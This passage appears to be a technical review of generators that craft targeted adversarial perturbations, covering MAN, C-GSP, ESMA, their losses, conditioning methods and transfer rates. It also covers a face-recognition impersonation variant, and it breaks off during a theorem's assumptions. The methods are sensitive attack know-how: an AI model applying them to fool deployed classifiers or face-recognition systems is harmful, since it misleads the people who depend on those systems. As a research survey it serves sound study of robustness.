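# Multi-target perturbation generators: one network for many target classes, and transfer to classes absent from training

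## Targeted transfer and perturbation generators

An adversarial example is an image that has been deliberately and slightly altered, often too little for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. A perturbation generator is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation, a pattern of small pixel changes to add to the image. Each early generator aimed for either one specific wrong label or any wrong label. Since 2019, researchers have also built generators that take the desired label as a second input, so one trained network can target different labels, such as "sea lion" or "viaduct", for the same photograph of a dog.

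Most of the interest is in attacking classifiers that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker computes perturbations using an available classifier, the surrogate model, and tests them on a victim model, which somebody else trained separately, often with a different architecture. Success on the surrogate is a white-box result, and success on a victim is a black-box result. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose. Targeted transfer occurs when a perturbation made with the surrogate causes a victim to output the chosen label.

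The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, such that the victim $F$ scores class $c$ highest on the image $x + \delta$. The constraint means no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Most papers in this field set $\epsilon$ to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range.

### Why a chosen label transfers badly

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) were the first to study targeted transfer on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 images that five networks all classified correctly, chose for each a target label far in meaning from the true one, and optimised a perturbation against one network at a time. That network then assigned the target label to every image, but none of the other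 four did so for more than 4% of them. Untargeted perturbations of about the same size, from the same kind of optimiser, transferred far better, and the other networks classified only 5 to 39% of the images correctly.

The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23, more than a budget of 16 could permit, and making them even larger did not help, so a tight budget cannot explain the failure. The gap also appeared on a commercial service, Clarifai.com. Liu and colleagues sent it the targeted images made with one network, VGG-16, and subjectively judged that 57% received labels irrelevant to the true content and 2% received labels close to the target.

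Their explanation is geometric. For one image, they plotted the plane through it spanned by one network's gradient and a random direction, colouring each point by the label a network assigned. The correctly labelled region had much the same outline for all five networks, so a step that leaves it in one network tends to leave it in the others. Further out, the labels differed between networks, and no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane. The gradients of different networks were also nearly perpendicular to each other. An untargeted attack therefore only has to cross a boundary that the surrogate and victim roughly share, while a targeted attack has to reach the victim's region for a particular label, such as "sea lion", and the surrogate's gradient is a poor guide to where that region lies. The plots cover only one image, but they fit the transfer figures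 well.

One remedy is to attack several networks at once. When Liu and colleagues optimised perturbations against four networks together, the fifth classified 11 to 46% of the images as the target class, though the perturbations were large, with a size of about 30. Another remedy is to use a generator, which can work with a single surrogate.

### Iterative attacks and generators

An iterative attack starts afresh with every image. It computes how the surrogate's loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the helpful direction, cuts the result back to the budget, and repeats. Adapted to a chosen class $c$, the update that Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* give is

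$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \mathrm{CE}(f(x+\delta_k),\, c)\big)$$

where $f$ is the surrogate, $\alpha$ the step size, and CE the cross-entropy, which is low when $f$ gives class $c$ a high probability.

Iterative targeted attacks built on a single surrogate model succeed almost perfectly on that model but often hardly at all on others. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow et al., 2018) describes a 2017 competition in which one team ran ten-step targeted attacks built on single models over 1,000 images and found hit rates close to zero on other models. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong et al., 2021) reports the same pattern for MIM, an iterative attack with momentum, whose success rate was 99.9% on the surrogate Inception-v3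 and between 0.2% and 1.0% on six normally trained victim models.

The low success rates of iterative attacks are usually attributed to overfitting to a single image and a single network. I would treat the lowest figures with caution, because some come from attacks that stop early. Yang and colleagues ran MIM for ten steps. They ran Logit, an attack that raises the surrogate's raw score for the target, for 300 steps, and its success rate from Inception-v3 was still only 0.8 to 6.5%. But *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that the same attack rises from 31.4% at 20 steps to 71.8% at 300 for one pairing of surrogate and victim, and from 0.3 to 1.3% for another. Success depends heavily on the choice of networks, so "a few percent" is a better description of iterative attacks from the surrogates that generator papers favour than of iterative attacks in general.

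A generator moves the optimisation from the image to the network that perturbs images. Write $G(x)$ for the perturbation it produces for image $x$. Training for a single target class $t$ goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images. They need no labels.
2. Compute $G(x)$ for each, force it inside the budget, and add it to the image.
3. Pass the perturbed images to the surrogate, whose weights stay frozen.
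4. Compute the loss towards $t$, send its gradient back through the surrogate into $G$, and update the weights of $G$ only.

A designer can keep the output within the budget by scaling the whole pattern down, clipping each pixel at $\pm\epsilon$, or setting $\delta = \epsilon \tanh(o)$, where $o$ is the raw output. Because tanh stays between -1 and 1, the last method always meets the limit, and it avoids the sudden loss of gradient that clipping causes at the limit.

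After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate. Perturbing a new image takes one forward pass through $G$, which Yang and colleagues measured at about 15 milliseconds, roughly the time of a single iterative step. MIM's ten steps took 130 milliseconds, and Logit's 300 steps took 3,900.

Besides speed, researchers hope that generators will give better transfer. The same weights have to serve the whole training set, so a generator cannot fit them to the quirks of one photograph, and the patterns it learns often look like the target class. Such patterns are more likely to push another network toward that class. They can still exploit the surrogate's peculiarities, because every gradient comes from the surrogate.

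### One network per class

Later papers repeatedly use three single-target generators as baselines. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) introduced one of them, GAP, in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. GAP scales the generator's output to a norm limit and trains the generator with cross-entropy towards a fixed class. At a perturbation budget of 10, it averaged 89.1% across ten randomly chosen targets in a white-box test on Inception-v3. The paper's transfer results are for untargeted patterns.

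*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) presents CD-AP, which trains a generator on paintings, comics or medical scans and then uses it to attack classifiers of ordinary photographs. It introduces a "relativistic" loss that compares the classifier's outputs for the perturbed and clean images. In the targeted version, the clean-image term does not depend on the generator, so the generator is effectively trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

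*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) presents TTP, which drops the class label from the loss. The generator learns to make the distribution of the frozen network's outputs for perturbed images match that for real images of the target class. It also learns to match the similarities among images within a batch. The reasoning is that class boundaries differ between networks, so what a generator learns from a loss based on them will not transfer to other networks.

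All of these need a new network for each new target. TTP trains each network for 20 epochs on 50,000 source images, which makes a million image passes, or two million with the augmented copies that the method also perturbs. It uses 1,300 images of the target class as well. To cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an attacker would have to train and store 1,000 generators. Training them would take 20,000 epochs, a billion image passes (two billion with the copies), and about as many target images as the whole ImageNet training set contains. Yang and colleagues left single-target generators out of their 1,000-class comparison for this reason.

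### One network for many classes

A multi-target generator receives the class as an input, so $G(x)$ becomes $G(x, c)$. Its general training objective is

$$\min_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\; c \sim \mathcal{C}}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x + G(x,c)),\, c\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to } \|G(x,c)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of training images and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of target classes. The loop is the one above with one addition: for each image the trainer also draws a target at random, gives it to the generator, and measures the loss towards that target. If $\mathcal{C}$ holds only one class, the objective is that of a single-target generator trained with cross-entropy. With more classes in $\mathcal{C}$, one set of weights has to hold the patterns for all of them.

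The condition is the input that specifies which class the generator should target. The simplest condition is a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position of the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. It identifies the class but doesn't describe it, so the vector for "tabby cat" is as far from the vector for "tiger cat" as from the vector for "viaduct".

A text embedding, the vector that a text encoder computes from a phrase, describes the class at least roughly, and related classes tend to get similar vectors. The usual encoder here is CLIP's. CLIP was trained on a very large number of captioned images so that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors. In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) give CLIP the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name and get a vector of 512 numbers.

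The condition also has to get into the computation somehow. The simple way is to copy its numbers to every position of the image's feature map, as extra channels. Cross-attention is a more selective way. Let $z$ be the image features inside the generator and $e$ the condition. Learned matrices turn $z$ into queries $Q$, and $e$ into keys $K$ and values $V$, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

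where $d$ is the length of a query. Each part of the image thus compares its query with the keys, and the comparison yields weights that add up to 1. It then takes in the values mixed in those proportions. The selectivity only matters if the condition has several parts, such as words or patches of an image; with a single key the weight is always 1, and every query takes in the same vector.

### The usual test

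Yang and colleagues set up the test that later papers have largely kept. It uses the 1,000 images of the ImageNet-NeurIPS set, from the 2017 competition, and eight target classes from an earlier study. The generator perturbs every image towards every target, which makes 8,000 attacks per victim model. The perturbation budget is 16, and the surrogate is usually Inception-v3 or ResNet-152. Papers report the targeted success rate, which is the share of attacked images that a model assigns to the chosen class, averaged over the eight targets. On this test CD-AP, with eight separate networks trained against Inception-v3, reached 32 to 60% on the six victim models where MIM had almost no success.

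This rate differs from the "fooling rate" in the survey by Gu and colleagues, which is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. A table that mixes the two rates would make any attack with poor white-box success look better than it is.

The budget also strongly affects the results. When Yang and colleagues halved it from 16 to 8, the black-box success rate of their label-conditioned generator, C-GSP, against ResNet-152 fell from 49.6% to 16.3%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) keeps 16 for targeted attacks, on the grounds that distortion alone seldom produces one specific label, and reports nearly 0% success for most attacks at a budget of 4. Success rates at 16 therefore do not show how well a much fainter perturbation would work.

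I think the bigger weakness is the small number of targets. Eight classes are only 0.8% of ImageNet's classes, and some classes are harder to target than others. Even in the white-box setting, GAP reached 98.1% for "jigsaw puzzle" but 87.4% for "hamster". More importantly, the case for a shared generator depends on it working for hundreds of classes, and a network that handles eight classes well may not handle two hundred. Yang and colleagues found that success fell as they added targets to one network, and for the 1,000-class test they split the classes among 20 networks, with 50 classes each.

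All eight targets are also seen classes, meaning that the generator was trained with them as targets. The objective doesn't directly constrain $G(x, c)$ for an unseen class, one outside $\mathcal{C}$. With one-hot conditions, the generator is unlikely to work for an unseen class, because the entry for that class is zero throughout training and the weights attached to it are never trained. A text or image embedding of an unseen class lies in the same space as the embeddings used in training, perhaps close to some of them, so the generator might produce a suitable perturbation for it.

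That leaves two questions for experiment. How much less often does an attack succeed on unknown classifiers when many target classes share one generator than when each class has its own? Can a shared generator make a victim classifier predict a class that was never a target during the generator's training?

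## 2019 to 2022: one generator told the target class by a label

The earliest multi-target generators received only a label for the target class. Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) introduced the Multi-target Adversarial Network (MAN) in *Once a MAN*. They call it the first multi-target generator, and they trained it to target all 1,000 ImageNet classes. GAP++ followed in 2020, and C-GSP, by Yang and colleagues, in 2021.

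### MAN and GAP++

MAN first encodes the image as a feature map, a stack of $C$ grids called channels, each recording how strongly a visual feature appears at each position. A decoder then turns the feature map back into an image. Han and colleagues tried two ways of inserting the label between these steps.

In the version called MANc, they copy the one-hot label to every position of the feature map. With $K$ classes this adds $K$ channels, and a convolutional layer mixes the $C + K$ channels back down to $C$. Because the label is the same everywhere, the layer's output at position $p$ is, away from the edges,

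$$M'(p) = (A * M)(p) + B\,t$$

where $M$ is the image's feature map, $t$ the one-hot label, and $A$ and $B$ the weights that the layer applies to each. As $t$ contains a single 1, the term $Bt$ picks out one column of $B$. So each class has its own list of $C$ numbers, which the layer adds equally at every position. The later layers have to turn that uniform shift into a pattern with shapes in it.

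In the other version, MANr, a small network converts the label into $C$ numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies each channel by its number, so the label can only scale channels down, each by a different amount. MANc transferred better on ImageNet, while MANr did better in most cases on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. Han and colleagues think recalibrating the channels is harder on large images because the feature maps are larger.

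The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x^*),\, t\big) + \alpha\,\|x - x^*\|_2$$

Here $x^*$ is the perturbed image and $\alpha$ weights the second term, which measures the overall size of the change. Before testing, Han and colleagues rescale each perturbation so that its $\ell_2$ norm is exactly $10\sqrt{N}$ for an image of $N$ pixel values. This fixes the root-mean-square change at 10 but doesn't limit the change to any single pixel, so a few pixels may change by much more than the 16 that most later papers allow. MAN's success rates are therefore not comparable with those from the usual test.

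A single multi-target generator needs far less training and far fewer parameters than a separate generator for each class. Han and colleagues trained MAN for 280,000 steps of 32 images, drawing a random label for each image, or about 9,000 images per class. Their single-target generators each needed 120,000 steps. By their count, covering ImageNet with GAP would take 1,000 networks with 7.84 billion parameters in total and 120 million steps, while MANc has 10.74 million parameters.

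MANc was tested on 5,000 images, each with ten random targets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it hit the target on 99.2% of attempts against VGG-16 itself, 66.8% against the closely related VGG-19 and 2.5% against ResNet-152. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the rates were 98.1% on ResNet-152 itself, 55.4% on ResNet-101 and under 8% on the two VGG networks. One generator could handle a thousand labels on its surrogate, and its perturbations often worked on similar architectures but rarely on different ones.

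The thousand labels may be to blame for that. Yang and colleagues cite Han's group as claiming that too many categories make transfer hard, but Han's group was discussing generators that each served a single target. Those generators' success between VGG and ResNet networks stayed below 25% on ImageNet but was mostly above 88% from VGG-16 to ResNets on CIFAR-10. Han's group guessed that a particular class is harder to hit when the classifier has many to choose from. They did not measure what happens as a generator takes on more targets.

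The choice of surrogate also appears to matter a great deal, and a VGG surrogate can transfer very poorly even when the generator has only one target class to learn. Yang and colleagues trained their own generator for the single target "sea lion" at a budget of 10. It succeeded on 0.14% of images when trained on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-152, and on 29.8% when the two models were swapped.

The one direct comparison in *Once a MAN* actually favours sharing. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-32 as the surrogate, Han and colleagues trained MANr either for one fixed target or for random targets, with the same number of steps, and then tested both on the same target:

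| Victim | Trained for one target | Trained for random targets |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.7% | 67.7% |
| VGG-19 | 75.7% | 82.2% |
| ResNet-14 | 90.5% | 93.4% |

White-box success was above 99% either way. Han and colleagues conjecture that competition between labels pushes the generator towards features that generalise better, and they regard the table as proof. The results fit the conjecture, but they did not examine the features. Handling ten classes of tiny images is also much easier than handling the hundreds of classes for which a shared generator is most useful.

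A shared generator also has a defensive use, because its examples cover many targets. Han and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-32 on perturbed CIFAR-10 images with their correct labels, then tested it on perturbations made with the iterative method MIM at a larger norm of $16\sqrt{N}$. Accuracy was 10.6% without fine-tuning, 63.4% with examples from one GAP generator, 79.1% with examples from ten, and 81.1% with examples from a single MANc. The test perturbations were all computed against the original ResNet-32, so an attacker who computed them against the fine-tuned network would probably do better.

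Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GAP++*, insert the label later in the network, just before the layers that enlarge the feature map back to image size. Their main addition is an all-zero label that stands for "any wrong class". During training they pair it with the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability, so one network learns both targeted and untargeted attacks. They tested only white-box attacks, on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and concede that the method transfers weakly. For five target digits they report targeted rates of 11.6 to 13.3%, against 11.5 to 12.5% for separate GAP networks. Even these white-box results are hard to interpret, because roughly a tenth of the images show any given digit before the attack.

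### How C-GSP builds a perturbation

C-GSP, which some later papers call HGN, keeps MAN's idea of copying the label across the feature map. It changes how the label is encoded and how the output stays within the budget:

1. A mapping network, made of a few fully connected layers and a normalisation layer, turns the one-hot label into a vector $w$ of $M$ numbers.
2. An encoder turns the image into a feature map with $N$ channels.
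3. The generator copies $w$ to every position and attaches it to the feature map, which then has $N + M$ channels.
4. Further layers turn this into a raw output $f$ of the same size as the image.
5. The perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon \cdot (W * \tanh(f))$, where $W$ is a small blurring filter.

Since there are only $K$ possible labels, the trained mapping network is equivalent to a table of $K$ vectors, one per class. It saves room in the feature map because $M$ need not grow with the number of classes, whereas MANc needs a channel for every class. Otherwise the label works as it does in MANc. The next layer receives the same vector at every position and adds the same class-specific shift everywhere.

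The filter in the last step is a Gaussian kernel of size 3, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Averaging values between -1 and 1 keeps them in that range, so the perturbation stays within the budget. Earlier attacks used such smoothing against adversarially trained classifiers, which learn to resist adversarial examples by training on them. CD-AP can apply it only after its generator is trained, and this works poorly. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues found that smoothing CD-AP's perturbations cut its success rate on Inception-v4 from 57.6% to 31.3% and raised it on three adversarially trained victims only from about 2% to about 5%.

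This is probably because the blur removes fine detail that the finished perturbations depend on. C-GSP applies the same filter during training, so its generator has to learn patterns that still work after blurring.

Yang and colleagues measured this change separately, using single-target generators in the CD-AP framework. Smoothing during training instead of afterwards raised success on the three adversarially trained victims by 23.7 to 32.7 percentage points. Replacing the clipping of pixel values with tanh added 4.4 to 12.9 points on five normally trained victims. Neither change requires a multi-target generator. One C-GSP network outscores eight separate CD-AP networks on the usual eight-class test, but the better output stage may account for much of the margin.

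The generator needs real images to train on, but they can be quite different from the ones it will attack. Yang and colleagues compared training on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, 82,000 everyday scenes from the MS-COCO collection, and 50,000 comics images. Success rates on DenseNet-201 were 79.9%, 70.3% and 60.4% respectively. The collections differ in both size and content, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the drop. A generator trained on random noise performed very weakly even on the surrogate.

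### One training step

Suppose the generator serves eight targets and each training step uses 32 images, the batch size in the paper. The trainer draws the images, then draws a target for each image independently, so a photograph of a beagle might get the target "viaduct".

The mapping network turns the label for "viaduct" into its vector, and the generator computes a raw output for the photograph. The tanh function turns a raw output of 0.5 into 0.46, which is a change of 7.4 at a budget of 16. A raw output of 2 becomes a change of 15.4. The filter then averages neighbouring changes, and the trainer adds the result to the photograph.

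Next the surrogate classifies the perturbed photograph. If it gives "viaduct" a probability of 0.02, the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$. The gradient of that loss with respect to the surrogate's raw score for class $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = c]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and the last term is 1 for the target and 0 for every other class. For "viaduct" this is -0.98. If "beagle" has probability 0.7, its gradient is 0.7. A step against the gradient therefore pushes the score for "viaduct" up and the score for "beagle" down, and leaves classes with almost no probability nearly alone.

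The trainer backpropagates this gradient through the frozen surrogate, the filter and the tanh function to the weights. The tanh function multiplies it by $1 - \tanh^2(f)$, which is 0.79 where the raw output is 0.5 and 0.07 where it is 2, so a pixel close to the limit can still change, but slowly. The trainer then averages the gradients over the 32 images and updates the generator and the mapping network.

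The targets compete in that average because all eight share the encoder and decoder weights. When the update for "viaduct" would raise a weight and the update for another target would lower it, the two partly cancel. Adding targets also leaves fewer images for each one. With eight targets, a batch of 32 holds four images per target on average, but with 200, a given class appears only about once every six steps.

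### Why more classes might hurt

Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP with 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 targets and plotted its success on Inception-v3 and VGG-16. They report good results up to a moderate number of targets and a decline beyond that. They attribute the decline to limited capacity, since a single generator can represent only so many class patterns.

Both plots have axes running from 70 to 100%, but C-GSP with eight targets reached only 45% on VGG-16 when trained against Inception-v3. The curves therefore probably show white-box success, with each network serving as its own surrogate, rather than transfer. If so, they show that fitting the surrogate gets harder with more targets, but the effect on an unknown victim could be larger or smaller.

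MAN also fits poorly with the capacity explanation. With about 11 million parameters, it targeted all 1,000 classes and made VGG-16 predict the target class over 99% of the time. Its $\ell_2$ constraint is looser in one respect, since it allows large changes to single pixels, and MAN has no blurring filter to remove fine detail. Still, a network of modest size can evidently store a thousand usable patterns for one surrogate.

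Training time could also explain part of C-GSP's decline. If every generator gets the same number of steps, one with 200 targets trains on each target a twentieth as often as one with 10. Yang and colleagues do not state whether they lengthened training as they added classes. Training the larger generators for longer would help show how much of the decline comes from limited capacity and how much from too little training.

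Their other explanation is interference between similar classes. To measure similarity they use the last layer of the surrogate, which computes the score for class $c$ as $z_c = d_c \cdot h$, apart from a constant. Here $h$ is the surrogate's internal description of the image and $d_c$ is the weight vector of the class. Two classes with similar weight vectors get similar scores for almost any image. For "tabby cat" to beat "tiger cat", the quantity

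$$z_{\text{tabby}} - z_{\text{tiger}} = (d_{\text{tabby}} - d_{\text{tiger}}) \cdot h$$

has to be positive, and when the two vectors nearly coincide, that takes a perturbation aimed at the small difference between them. A generator that serves both classes needs patterns that share most of their content but differ in exactly the right detail.

Yang and colleagues compared a generator trained on ten diverse classes with one trained on ten similar classes. The generator for similar classes reached a higher final loss and transferred worse, which they attribute to mutual influence among the conditions. But the comparison is confounded because a similar set and a diverse set must consist largely of different classes. A class with near neighbours may be a hard target even for a generator trained on that class alone, since the victim model can easily predict "tiger cat" when the attacker wanted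 "tabby cat". A cleaner test would keep "tabby cat" as the target and change only the other nine classes used to train the generator.

### Splitting the classes among generators

If both explanations are right, the remedy is to use several generators, each with a moderate number of dissimilar classes. Yang and colleagues pick the groups with a k-determinantal point process (k-DPP), which draws $k$ items at random but favours varied selections.

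The method starts from a table $L$ of similarities between the classes' weight vectors. An RBF kernel fills in the table, giving 1 for identical vectors and values closer to 0 the further apart they are. The probability of drawing a group $S$ of $k$ classes is then

$$P(S) \propto \det(L_S)$$

where $L_S$ is the part of the table that concerns the classes in $S$. The determinant is large when the classes are dissimilar and approaches zero when two of them are nearly the same.

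A made-up example with four classes shows the effect. Let "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" have similarity 0.9, and likewise "viaduct" and "steel arch bridge", while every cat has similarity 0.1 with every bridge. For a group of two classes with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$:

| Group | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| Two bridges | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| One cat and one bridge (four possible groups) | 0.99 each | 22.8% each |

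The method thus draws a mixed pair about 91% of the time, compared with 67% for a uniform draw. When it does, the two remaining classes are also a cat and a bridge, so both generators get a diverse set.

There are too many groups of 50 among 1,000 classes to calculate a determinant for each, so the sampler works from the eigenvectors of $L$. It first chooses $k$ of them at random, with large eigenvalues more likely. Then it draws the classes one at a time. After each draw, it removes that class's direction from the chosen eigenvectors, which makes similar classes less likely to be drawn later.

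In the example, the sampler chooses the two largest eigenvectors 82% of the time. One gives all four classes equal weight, and the other contrasts cats with bridges. Every class then has a 25% chance of being picked first. If "tabby cat" is picked first, the sampler removes that direction, which leaves a vector that involves only the bridges. Each bridge then has a 50% chance of being picked second, and "tiger cat" cannot be picked.

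Yang and colleagues repeat the procedure until each class has a group. Later groups are drawn from fewer classes, and the last presumably consists of whatever is left. Yang and colleagues do not compare their groups with random ones. Fifty classes drawn at random from 1,000 would already be fairly mixed, so a large advantage over a deliberately close set does not mean that the k-DPP is much better than random grouping.

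### The 1,000-class test

To cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues trained 20 generators against Inception-v3, each responsible for 50 classes. An attacker picks the generator whose group contains the target class and runs it once per image. They tested the generators on the 2017 competition images, with targets from all 1,000 classes and a budget of 16.

The comparison is with iterative attacks, which can take any class as the target without training. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, as Gu and colleagues describe, so that the perturbation depends less on exact positions. SI-DIM also computes gradients on copies of the image whose pixel values it has divided by powers of two. The last column is the plain average over the six victims:

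| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP, 20 generators | 35.9% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 26.8% | 22.9% | 26.6% | 29.1% |
| SI-DIM | 4.3% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Logit | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| DIM | 2.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

No iterative attack in the test exceeded 4.7% on any victim. Inception-v3 is a poor surrogate for iterative attacks, but the gap is wide even allowing for that, and it shows that label-conditioned generators remain useful well beyond eight classes.

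On the same six victims, a single C-GSP generator with eight targets averaged 51.1%, compared with 29.1% when each generator covered 50 classes. The iterative attacks, which share nothing between classes, also fell. SI-DIM had averaged 3.5% on the eight targets, Logit 3.2% and DIM 2.4%. They lost between 30 and 43% of their success, and C-GSP lost 43%. This suggests that the original eight classes are easier than average, and that much of C-GSP's drop comes from the targets themselves rather than from putting more classes in each generator. However, the iterative attacks' rates are low enough to be noisy, and an attack that starts at 3% may not respond to harder targets in the same way as one that starts at 51%.

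The generators' speed matters most for large sets of images. At the speeds Yang and colleagues measured with Inception-v3, C-GSP would perturb the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set in 12.5 minutes, DIM in 3.6 hours and Logit in 54 hours. The gap widens with a larger surrogate such as ResNet-152, with which Logit takes about 5,550 milliseconds per image and C-GSP about 10. These times exclude training the 20 generators. Yang and colleagues do not report how long that took, so the iterative attacks may still be faster overall for a handful of images.

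Yang and colleagues also adapted the method to face recognition, where the target is a person the attacker wants to impersonate. The loss is the squared distance between the surrogate's description of the perturbed face and its description of a reference photograph of the target. With ArcFace as the only surrogate and one target identity, the attack succeeded on 52.2 to 83.5% of pairs against four other recognition models. With five identities, it succeeded on 47.9 to 67.8%. DIM reached at most 44.3%. DIM's rates also fell on every model when the number of identities went from one to five, so again the extra targets may have been harder.

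### The perturbation without the image

To find out why the perturbations transfer, Yang and colleagues removed the photograph and showed the classifiers only the perturbation. They stretched its range from $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ to the full range of an image:

$$q = 255 \cdot \frac{\delta + \epsilon}{2\epsilon}$$

At a budget of 16, a pixel the attack leaves unchanged becomes mid-grey, an increase of 16 becomes full brightness, and a decrease of 16 becomes black. This stretching multiplies every change by about eight.

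They made 1,000 such pictures with a generator trained against Inception-v3 and fed them to three other networks. The mean confidence in the target class was 0.46 for DenseNet-201, 0.44 for Inception-v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152. For MIM's perturbations, it was below 0.01. In one example, a classifier's top classes were viaduct, castle and steel arch bridge for the generator's "viaduct" pattern, and binder, envelope and dishwasher for MIM's pattern.

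Yang and colleagues also compared all the class scores for a perturbed photograph with those for its stretched perturbation alone. In their plotted examples, the correlation was 0.97 for C-GSP and -0.11 for MIM, so the photograph contributed very little to the scores with C-GSP.

This is good evidence that the generator produces patterns that several networks recognise as the target class. MIM's perturbations also make the surrogate predict the target class almost always, but other networks don't recognise the perturbations on their own as that class. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator's patterns transfer because networks trained on the same kind of data learn similar features for the same class.

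The test is less informative about how much of the transfer this explains. In a real attack the pattern is about eight times fainter and has to outweigh the photograph's evidence for another class, so a network that recognises the stretched version may not recognise the faint one. The three networks also rank differently on the two tasks. DenseNet-201 was slightly more confident than Inception-v4 about the patterns alone, but in the eight-class test C-GSP's success rate was 46.4% on DenseNet-201 and 66.9% on Inception-v4. Yang and colleagues do not name the targets they used for the confidence test, so the two sets of figures may not cover the same classes. But a gap of 20 points suggests that something else helps, perhaps weaknesses that Inception-v4 shares with its predecessor, the surrogate.

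The test also does not show whether sharing one generator across classes matters. Unlike MIM, C-GSP trains on many images, uses a blurring filter and takes a label as input, and any of these differences could make the patterns more recognisable. Repeating the test with single-target generators that use the same filter and tanh output would isolate the effect of sharing.

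## 2023: aiming at the target class's easiest images

MAN and C-GSP train their generators with cross-entropy towards the target class. *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability* (Gao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Easy Sample Matching Attack (ESMA), which also uses the class index as the condition but trains the generator to make the surrogate's output for a perturbed photograph match its output for a few target-class images that are especially easy for the surrogate.

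### The argument from sample density

Work on untargeted attacks had recommended nearly the opposite. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a finding that adversarial examples from low-density regions, where training images are sparse, are more likely to transfer between models trained on the same data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, likewise proposed pushing an image away from its original distribution. Gao and colleagues object that a targeted attack has to reach one particular class, which may be nowhere near a sparse region. They argue as follows:

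1. Networks trained on the same data agree more where a class's training images lie close together.
2. A perturbation towards such a dense region of the target class should therefore work on several networks.
3. Density is hard to measure for images, because in so many dimensions nearly all of them lie far apart.
4. Images with a low loss tend to lie in dense regions, so the attacker can aim at those instead.

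They define the density of class $j$ around an image $x_0$ as the number of its training images within distance $r$, divided by the volume of that ball:

$$\rho = \frac{n}{\mathrm{vol}\,B(x_0, r)}$$

Their first illustration uses 200 points from two overlapping clouds in the plane and three small networks of different shapes. A trained network bends its boundary around an outlier, leaving a small pit inside the other class's region. Other networks that fit the same outlier form similar pits, which could explain why untargeted perturbations into sparse regions transfer. The three networks' outputs were most alike in the dense regions.

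### How far the theorems reach

The first theorem compares two networks on the $n$ training images in a ball. It assumes that their average output probabilities on those images differ by at most $\gamma$. With $K$ classes, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, their averages over all images of the class in that ball, including new ones, then differ by at most

$$8C\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2n}}{b}\right) + 6\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n}} + \gamma$$

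where $C$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the networks. For a ball of fixed size, the bound is tighter where the class is denser.

The bound is too loose to explain much about real networks. With ten classes and 95% confidence, its second term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, unless the ball contains at least 108 training images. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 10,800 images, and an ImageNet class has about 1,300. The bound also concerns averages, so two networks could satisfy it and still disagree on every image.

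More importantly, it covers only real images of the target class, whereas the attack adds a faint pattern to images of other classes. A related theorem in *TRS* (2021) extends to perturbed images, but only if the attack limits how far their distribution drifts from that of clean images.

The second theorem is meant to link density with low loss. It follows the average loss $R$ in a ball during stochastic gradient descent, under four assumptions:

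- The loss gradients change smoothly with the weights and with the image.
- The gradient with respect to the weights has a bounded size.
- The local loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla R\|^2 \ge \mu(R - R^*)$, where $R^*$ is its minimum. Any point where the gradient vanishes is then a global minimum.
- Every image in the ball pulls the weights at least partly in the direction of the ball's average gradient.

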